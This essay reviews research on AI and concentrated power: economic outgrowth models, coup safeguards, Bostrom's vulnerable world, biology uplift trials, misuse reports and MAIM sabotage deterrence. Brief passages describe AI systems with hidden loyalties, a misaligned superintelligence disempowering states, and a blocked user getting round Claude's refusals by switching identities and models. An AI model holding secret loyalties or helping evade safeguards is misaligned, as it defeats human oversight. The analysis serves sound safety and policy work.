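The example assumes that one country grows faster, and it leaves out trade, imitation, limits on resources and nuclear deterrence. Imitation would change the result a lot, as the last column shows. If copying the leader let everyone else grow by 20 per cent a year, the leader would need about 41 years to reach 90 per cent.

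Forethought argues that growth rates might diverge even if every country had the same technology. At present, a richer country can buy more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output and so allow it to build even more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so the biggest economy would grow fastest.

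In Forethought's equation, output at time *t* is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate is therefore always *k* times current output. If two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, initially growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year, their outputs after ten years are 150 and 67, and the larger country's share has risen from 60 to 69 per cent. After fifteen years their outputs are 600 and 100, and the larger country's share is 86 per cent. The larger country's output becomes infinite before the end of the seventeenth year, so the equation can describe only a limited period before physical constraints limit growth.

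Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. Even if AI can design a better factory in an afternoon, the time needed to build it could still limit growth. Carvalho describes an unlikely but disastrous case in which world output shrinks as AI and robots displace people.

In Forethought's calculation for a single company, the result depends heavily on how fast physical capital can double. The company has a monopoly on the best AI but needs to own more productive physical capital than everyone else, who have about $400 trillion worth. If it buys $1 trillion worth and doubles that every month, it has $512 trillion worth after nine months. But Forethought estimates that just after AGI, doubling would take about a year. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion worth after nine months and would need more than eight years to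 catch up with the rest of the world, which is a long time to keep its monopoly and hold off its own government. In a later note, Forethought says that faster doubling is more plausible if AI has already improved itself far beyond AGI.

**Whether one country would be big enough.** When countries trade, their economies grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc has to start with more than half of world output. It thinks a lead in AI could get the United States past half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 per cent. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 per cent.) The comparison is shaky because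 Britain began with a small share and never produced most of the world's goods. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc is a much more plausible candidate than a single country.

The leading country might not be able to do without the others, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned before it could produce advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged and give it a strong negotiating position. But the losses would be equal only by coincidence. A leader without the chip machines could lose far more than the countries that had them, which would make it the weaker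 side. Forethought's alternative, a gradual separation, is more plausible, but it would give the other countries time to prepare too.

The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that others would copy the technology. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, built on training methods that American companies had developed. A government also can't easily stop a foreign buyer from taking a robot apart to copy it.

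By selling AI abroad, the leading country's own companies would make it easier for other countries to copy it. American AI, for example, would be worth most where it could direct workers and machines, and most of the world's factories are outside the United States. Workers in Germany might follow an American system's instructions to turn an existing plant into a robot factory, and a German firm would own the robots. If several AI companies competed for that contract, the German firm might keep most of the profit. The US government could ban such sales, but the country would give up revenue and perhaps lose the customers to China.

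A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, also on LessWrong, replies that leaks would stop once AI systems did all the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could get a job there. Even a small country could then outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This is a good answer for algorithms but a poor one for products, which have to leave the lab before they add anything to the country's economy.

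Forethought therefore expects the leader to succeed only if it makes a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home, which would conflict with the interests of its companies and the values of many of its citizens. A small group that had already seized the state with AI might make that effort, since it could forbid sales abroad, and the first route to domination would then lead to the second. The other possibility is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to leave authoritarian countries behind.

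A bloc of countries that tried to outgrow the rest of the world might not hold together. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might prefer not to form a bloc at all. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

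The leader might not keep its lead, because technology may eventually reach its limits and the followers would then catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming the resources of the solar system while it was still ahead. Most of the available energy is in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If each country claimed space in proportion to its output, a country with a temporary 90 per cent share of world output would gain a permanent 90 per cent share of these resources. It is uncertain whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take nearly everything, and whether other countries would let it.

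The largest omission in Forethought's analysis is military intervention, which it leaves out deliberately. A country with 90 per cent of world output would still not dominate a rival whose nuclear missiles could destroy its cities. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its much richer enemies still treat its weapons with care. To turn wealth into domination, the leading country would need a defence against such weapons or a way to disable them. A rival that expected this might act first, by sabotage or, as China considers in RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing, by war.

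### Proposed safeguards and their weak points

The most direct safeguard against a coup is to build AI systems that refuse to help with one. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to write this into the systems' rules and to audit models for hidden loyalties. But a refusal doesn't protect the public from people who can retrain the model, and they are the most dangerous plotters. Auditors would therefore have to inspect the training process and every later change as well as the finished system. They would also need AI tools from another developer, because the original developer's tools might share the hidden loyalty.

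Stix and colleagues recommend that companies decide which employees may use the strongest systems inside the company and for what, and set up a board to oversee this. Companies would also tell selected government agencies what the systems can do. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than twenty American and European legal texts, many of them only proposals, and found that "deploy" could usually cover a company's own use of its AI, so some of these measures might not need new legislation. But the recommendations are addressed to the companies, and a board that the chief executive appoints is unlikely to stop the chief executive. Reporting to the government helps against a company, but could make matters worse if the plotter is the head of state, who would learn which system to take. Reporting to a legislature and a court as well would reduce that risk.

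Sharing the best AI more widely would weaken the advantage of exclusive access. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best systems, so that a legislature could investigate an executive that had equally good AI. The branches would still have unequal power, since a court with an excellent model would have no soldiers. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* points to a similar problem in the economy, where a developer could make its systems available to everyone and still capture almost all the profit. Carvalho proposes competition policy as a remedy, though governments that regard AI companies as a national asset may not want to break them up. Each additional copy of a powerful system also gives thieves another chance to steal it, which matters if the system could help a rogue user.

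*AGI and World Government* proposes a safeguard in case one AGI project gets so far ahead that it becomes a world government in practice. The project's board would decide whom the AGI obeys, and if the AGI soon led to superintelligence, the board could overpower everyone else. Forethought would therefore prefer that a coalition of democracies run the project, so that other members could resist if one government turned authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, which might by then include digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. The arrangement would expire after some years, as the first agreement on the satellite consortium Intelsat did, and the members would then negotiate a permanent one.

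Forethought holds these views weakly, and the proposal would make an AI project harder for outside countries to restrain. They can restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding parts that its chip industry needs, but a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would have less to fear from either threat. Its members would therefore have to restrain one another. By the time the expiry date arrived, the coalition might also be strong enough to ignore it.

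## Bostrom's vulnerable world: mass destruction by individuals

Wider access to the strongest AI makes a coup harder, but it also helps anyone who wants to do harm. Bostrom gives the fullest argument that this could end in disaster in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His argument is about technology in general, and AI matters to it mainly because an AI system might supply the skill now needed to make a weapon of mass destruction.

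### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back.

His main example, "easy nukes", changes one fact about physics. Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

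Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why. If he convinced the US government, it could close every university physics department. The dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery for themselves. The government could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and broken glass would still be everywhere.

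In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without glass or electricity. The police raid homes and pay informants, and may execute people on the spot for having banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one. Even the better ending is a police state, so Bostrom treats harsh control as a result of disorder rather than an alternative to it.

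The story shows what a black ball would do, but not whether the urn contains one. The long run of inventions that didn't destroy civilisation is weaker evidence against a black ball than it looks, because nobody would be around to count them if one had, and because most date from times when people had far less power over nature. Bostrom calls the question open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there is no black ball.

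### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

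The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
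- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few "the apocalyptic residual".

Even well-run countries fail to prevent every murder. Civilisation can survive that failure because one murderer can usually kill only a few people.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability by who causes the damage and why.

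| Type | Example | Who causes the damage | Why it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Easy nukes | A few individuals or small groups | Mass destruction has become easy |
| **2a** | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Powerful states | Striking first pays |
| **2b** | Much worse global warming | A great many ordinary people | Each gains from doing slight damage |
| **0** | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | People who mean no harm | The technology has a hidden risk |

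Type 1 is the purest example of disorder caused by many actors. AI could also create a Type 2a vulnerability. Bostrom mentions a race to superintelligence in which the leader must either launch an unsafe system or lose to someone more reckless.

A Type 1 vulnerability requires a weapon that is either extremely easy to make or extremely destructive. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that would kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, also identifies biological weapons as a near-term danger, along with cyberattacks. Both depend heavily on software and could do great damage, and the barriers to both are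 falling. Martin says his ratings rest on intuition, but biology is where researchers have done most to measure what AI adds.

### The arithmetic of access

Suppose each user of a technology has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, and the users act independently. Each user has a 1 − *p* chance of not causing one, so the chance that none of *N* users causes a disaster is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table uses a *p* of one in a million.

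| Users | Chance of at least one disaster | The same if defences stop nine attempts in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The risk depends on the expected number of disasters, *N* times *p*. Defences that stop nine attempts in ten reduce this number as much as a tenfold cut in the number of users, and a tenfold rise in users would reverse the reduction.

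Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. That figure covers only motive, but *p* also depends on ability. If one user in a million wanted to cause a disaster and only one in a hundred of those could do it, *p* would be one in 100 million, and a million users would bring a risk of about 1 per cent. If AI enabled one in ten of them to do it, the risk would rise to about 10 per cent, even if no more users wanted a disaster.

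The risk also depends on the length of the period. If *p* is one in a million per year, 100,000 users create a 10 per cent risk in the first year and a 63 per cent risk over ten years.

Real users aren't independent, because they react to the same events. Bostrom expects that one successful attack would make the next more likely, since everybody would then know it could be done. A trick for getting round a model's safeguards could spread to thousands of people in a day, and a developer's fix could stop all of them at once. Suppose there is an even chance that a weapon doesn't work for anyone and an even chance that *p* is two in a million. Among a million users, the expected number of disasters is still one, but the chance of at least one falls from 63 to 43 per cent. When disasters happen, they therefore tend to come several at a time, which is harder on hospitals and governments.

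The value of *p* also changes as access spreads. The first people able to use a difficult technique may all work in a certain kind of laboratory, where employers can screen them, and Bostrom thinks such screening could help for the first few years. The general public would have a different *p*. But a determined attacker will try harder than most people to get access, so cutting the number of users from a million to 100,000 could reduce the risk by much less than the table suggests.

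The same arithmetic applies to people who mean well. Bostrom points out that if enough people can each take an action on their own, somebody probably will, however unwise it is. If twenty developers each had a 5 per cent chance of publishing the weights of a dangerous model, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would publish, and the most optimistic developer would in effect decide for everyone.

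Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers would cut the risk from a Type 1 vulnerability by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be. Devastating civilisation might take one attacker or many thousands. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one, which is unlikely when the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude. This argument holds if there are many attackers, but when the expected number of attacks is well below one, halving *p* nearly halves the risk. With 100,000 users in the table, the risk would fall from about 10 to about 5 per cent. Prevention therefore does the most good early, while few people have access.

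### How much AI helps a novice

Whether AI is creating a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how much it helps people who couldn't otherwise make such a weapon. The first studies found that it helped little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which access to GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. A RAND exercise likewise found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. Both studies assessed what people wrote and involved no laboratory work.

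*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to put novices in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

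The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

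This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn ordinary novices into competent virologists. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Compared with the internet alone, the models might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but they probably didn't increase it tenfold.

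Bostrom worries about exceptional individuals, not the average novice. A million users will include some who are far more able and persistent than anyone in a group of 77, and they may get more from the same model. Five people finished the core sequence without any AI. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't require anyone to join the steps into a whole project. A real attacker would have to do all of this while avoiding the police.

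The novices may have failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something and can't easily learn from text. If so, a cleverer chatbot may not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. At one stage, the participants had to make a choice that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. But according to their notebooks, only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate in the practical work was therefore 41 per cent among those 29, compared with 21 per cent if all 56 are counted.

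The 29 may have been the more capable participants, so the higher figure could overstate the others' practical skills. But it means that some of the failures came from faults in the models, which developers can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, say that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that society shouldn't count on inexperience to protect it.

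AI already helps novices a lot with biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biological problems relevant to security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (likely range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The AI often did better alone than when a novice used it, so the novices were not getting all they could from it.

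Zhang's fourfold gain and the laboratory figure of 1.4 come from different tasks, models and measures of success, so the difference between them does not measure the value of practical skill. Chan and colleagues warn against such direct comparisons, but they conclude that uplift so far is mainly digital. They also note that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory validation.

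Anthropic's tests show that a null result can quickly become outdated. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence in 2024 that Claude helped people with basic laboratory procedures. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude 4 models without the usual safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those who had only the internet. The two tests measured different things, so the change isn't all due to better models, and having a plan falls far short of having a weapon. But Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who had basic scientific training.

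No published laboratory trial as large as Hong and colleagues' has yet tested novices with 2026 models. Uplift in the laboratory seems to have been modest in mid-2025 and is probably larger now, by an unknown amount.

### Who has tried to misuse AI

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on misuse of its models over the previous nine months, including five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) describes several of them, none of which resembles an amateur working at home. One was a grant application, linked to a military research institute, for work on making a virus more transmissible. Another involved a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic judged that Claude had given only limited help in that case.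 The company's filters had kept the researcher from using its more capable systems.

Much of this research could also serve medicine, and the company often couldn't tell what its users intended. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) reports a clearer case from Google, which said that somebody had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. The request shows that the motive exists, though not whether that person could have followed the instructions.

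Such reports can't measure uplift, since nobody knows what the users would have achieved without AI. They also miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Even on a company's own servers, blocking users may not keep them out for long. The operator behind one of the blocked requests came back with new identities. When Claude refused a question, the operator's platform had automatically passed it on to models with looser rules.

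A state-linked institute with a better model poses a different problem from a million anonymous users. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain information and help with troubleshooting but still be limited by their lack of practical skill. Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment to use the same information. Insiders at a laboratory can get past checks that would stop a stranger. States gain least in relative terms because they already have experts, although a small improvement to a large weapons programme could matter more than a big improvement to an amateur's work.

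For cyberattacks, the change seems to have gone further. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that, according to Anthropic, elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and lone individuals can now pose threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. Anthropic was describing its most notable cases and had no comparison group. Still, I would expect a bigger effect in hacking, because it takes place entirely on computers, and Zhang found large gains in biology tasks done on computers.

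Hackers also provide some evidence about motives. Bostrom notes that they already attack city services for money, for ideology or out of curiosity, motives similar to those he imagines for people using easy nukes, but that far fewer hackers would be willing to destroy a city. A cyberattack can cause enormous losses and some deaths, but the victims can usually restore their systems, and only an extraordinary attack would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

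Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on biological risk so far. He is more concerned about specialised models trained directly on biological data, according to a New York Times analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. If he is right, tests of novices using chatbots could keep finding little effect while the danger from specialised models grew.

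### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom considers several ways to protect a vulnerable world and finds most of them too weak. Stopping all technological development would be a catastrophe in itself. Secrecy fails once others rediscover the idea, and controlling materials fails if they are widely available. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. He concludes that general protection would require both extremely effective preventive policing and global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

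Policing has to be so effective because so many people could attempt an attack. If a billion people had access to a city-destroying weapon and one in a million tried to use it, there would be a thousand attempts. To keep the chance of at least one success to 1 per cent, the police would have to stop all but about one attempt in 100,000.

Bostrom illustrates what this might take with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to the cloud. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer in a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The system would cost 140 dollars per person per year, or about 1.1 trillion dollars a year for eight billion people. Bostrom puts that at under 1 per cent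 of world output and thinks savings on ordinary crime could cover it.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be 8,000 plotters worldwide. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, 800,000 innocent people would be jailed. Even to stay within it, the system could wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000.

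Every country would have to take part, because a pathogen released in one could kill people in all of them. Bostrom compares a state that refused out of respect for its citizens' privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. He says that, as far as this hypothesis goes, it would in theory be satisfactory if a single superpower became dominant enough to impose the system on everyone else in an emergency. This would bring about domination by one actor for the stated purpose of preventing disorder caused by many.

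Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots survive, and that if a world government fell into the wrong hands, political progress might end for good. He leaves most of the case against his remedies to others. He doesn't claim that the remedies are desirable overall, only that the possibility of a black ball counts in their favour, in proportion to how likely it is.

A sceptic could agree to the Panopticon, but only once a black ball had appeared. Bostrom replies that building it would take years, while there might be only days of warning. He suggests building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, though he admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". To make abuse harder, several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could use it, and officials would see only the information they needed. He also argues that a system designed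 carefully in calm times might be safer than one that a frightened government built hastily after an attack.

That last argument is serious, given how governments behave after attacks. But a standby system has to stay out of the wrong hands for as long as it exists. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody seized it, the chance of it happening within fifty years would be 39 per cent, whether or not anyone ever drew a black ball. Requiring several bodies to agree protects people only while those bodies remain independent. A leader with an AI workforce that obeyed no one else could replace the bodies' staff, and if the AI that classified the video were secretly loyal to someone, that person could choose whom the police investigated.

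Martin describes a gradual version of the same danger. Governments set up surveillance that they need against rogue users, then extend it to other purposes until a totalitarian order becomes permanent. He notes that the two risks seem to call for contradictory measures. Heavy surveillance might even create more attackers by radicalising people who hate living under it. Bostrom himself points out that states with more control over their populations have fought bloodier wars, so stronger policing at home could make a first strike between states more likely.

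### Adapting before the capability spreads

Bostrom's case for surveillance depends on there being no other adequate defence. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) look for one. They assume that a capability exists and has spread to some extent, and ask how society can reduce the resulting harm. They compare this to building flood defences against climate change in addition to cutting emissions.

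Their reason is that control over AI models gets harder as the cost of building them falls. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least 4.6 million dollars to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. If regulators set a fixed limit on capability, they would eventually have to police small firms and perhaps individuals. People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards cheaply, and thieves can steal weights that a developer tried to keep secret. Nonproliferation policies, which try to keep dangerous systems from spreading, would therefore delay the problem but might not solve it.

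Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. If a terrorist uses AI to attack a power grid, avoidance includes better detection of intruders and agreements between countries to bring attackers to justice. Defence includes using AI to protect the network and sharing information about attacks. Remedy means backup systems and plans for rapid repair. In the access arithmetic, avoidance and defence both lower *p*. Remedy doesn't change the number of successful attacks, but it stops some from becoming disasters.

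How far this can go depends on the offence-defence balance, which differs by threat. Defenders can use the same discoveries about software flaws as attackers, so the main delay is getting everyone to install the repair, which can be slow in a hospital or a power station. Against a new pathogen, defenders have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug while the disease spreads. AI may greatly speed up the design without speeding up the other steps nearly as much.

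Adaptation doesn't fully answer Bostrom, who supports a version of it himself. His principle of "differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that protection arrives first or soon after. He warns that this can't solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage even when both sides have the best possible technology. Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about how well their suggested measures would work, and nobody has shown whether defence against engineered pathogens would win in the end. It would be rash to accept permanent surveillance before finding out.

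Defenders have roughly as long to prepare as it takes an open-weight model to match the restricted model in which the danger first appears. They can use that time best if they have access to the restricted model. Filters that stop terrorists from asking about viruses also hinder vaccine researchers, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, so developers need a way to exempt trusted scientists.

Britain has started to do this. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has 100 million pounds from the government and commitments of up to 200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now".

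RAND recommends several layers of protection: restricting access, screening orders for the ingredients of a weapon, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. If each of these four layers stopped 80 per cent of the attempts that reached it, one attempt in 625 would get through. This assumes that the layers fail independently, but an AI that could help an attacker past one layer might also help with the others.

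Orders for synthetic DNA are an obvious place for a check, because that is where a computer design becomes a physical substance. The United States has imposed new rules on such orders, and biosecurity experts have given them tempered praise, according to a Science article that Homeland Security Newswire listed in November 2026. Chan and colleagues caution that many screening systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences and could miss one that AI had redesigned, so the checks will have to improve along with the models. They would still be far less intrusive than a freedom tag, since they affect only people who order DNA. Bostrom also recommends better air filters, which require no surveillance.

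## Superintelligence Strategy: one plan against both dangers

Bostrom's remedy for mass destruction by individuals was close surveillance, which a dominant superpower might have to impose on everyone else. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to keep dangerous AI from terrorists without letting any state dominate. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, treats a state's bid for an AI monopoly and a rogue user's attack as parts of one problem. The three elements of its plan come from Cold War nuclear policy.

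Deterrence is meant to prevent domination by one actor. Any state that tried to dominate the others through superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by covertly spoiling training runs or, if necessary, by damaging data centres. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in retaliation.

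Nonproliferation addresses the danger of disorder caused by many actors. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard model weights against theft, and models would have safeguards against dangerous requests. The third element, competitiveness, covers what a state needs to stay strong in the meantime, such as domestic chip factories in case China invades Taiwan.

### Why rivals would threaten sabotage

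TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China were about to build superintelligence. It predicts that Xi Jinping would respond to an American project in the same way, and that Vladimir Putin would too, since Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out several premises that this reasoning depends on. Automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. The leader could then interfere with its adversaries' AI projects, build an economic and military advantage, and invent "wonder weapons". China would be watching closely enough to foresee this. China would also have a reason to stop an American project even if it trusted American intentions, because a misaligned superintelligence could disempower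 both countries.

But MAIM only restrains states from dominating each other. A president or chief executive could seize power at home using obedient AI well short of superintelligence, and foreign governments might see no reason to intervene. MAIM's effect on disorder is mixed. Several states would keep strong AI, so thieves would have more places to steal it from, but none of the stolen systems would be superintelligent.

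### Whether sabotage can deter

To deter a project, a state must be able to detect it. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the same chips can serve customers one day and train a more capable model the next. Progress through better software is even harder to detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies detection as a weakness of the plan.

False alarms could be as dangerous as missed projects. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a rival makes a real bid for dominance, and that spies notice 90 per cent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of years without a bid. Only about 27 per cent of alarms would then be real, so a government that acted on all of them would mostly be attacking ordinary AI development.

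Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to let each other see what their data centres are doing. That would reassure rivals about declared centres, but a government secretly pursuing superintelligence would use an undeclared one.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes two opposite views of this uncertain period. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long stretch in which nobody knows how close the others are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that the race is already making companies cut corners on safety and security. Speed also creates another problem for MAIM, because it gives rivals less time to confirm an alarm before they have to act on it.

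Sabotage also has to work in time. If a country is nine months from superintelligence and each attack sets it back by three months, its rival has to succeed every three months to hold it off indefinitely. Stuxnet, a computer worm found in 2010, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium. An early attack on an AI project would look like aggression against ordinary business. A late one might fail because the AI is good at defending its own data centre, or because the developer has already copied the weights elsewhere. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that such an arrangement would succeed.

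The victim's response has to stay limited too. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments announce an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps from covert interference to open attack, so that nobody mistakes a small step for the start of a war. They also recommend putting data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. This is sensible, but leaders may be more willing to order an attack that will kill few people.

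In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a government can't easily deter covert cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations if it doesn't know who is responsible. Training runs also fail by accident, so a government might retaliate for sabotage that never happened.

Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on an AI project: protect it so well that an attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation, or offer rivals something better, such as shared technology. Good protection would undermine MAIM, because a state that no longer feared sabotage could make a bid for dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile defences, and in 1972 agreed to limit them, which kept both countries vulnerable. An equivalent treaty for AI would require governments to leave their most valuable computers open to attack. But nonproliferation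 requires them to protect the weights on those computers from theft, and many of the measures that keep out thieves would also keep out saboteurs.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly was destabilising but eventually gave way to the stability of MAD, and that AI may follow the same course. AI Frontiers points out that MAIM, unlike MAD, isn't built around retaliatory strikes. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker with its surviving missiles, so the attacker gains nothing by moving first. Under MAIM, rivals have to stop the leader before it succeeds, and they may not get a second chance.

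They would still have their nuclear weapons, though. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at once, using a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or deliver the bombs by other means. A perfect missile defence would face similar difficulties. Even a country with an enormous economic lead therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

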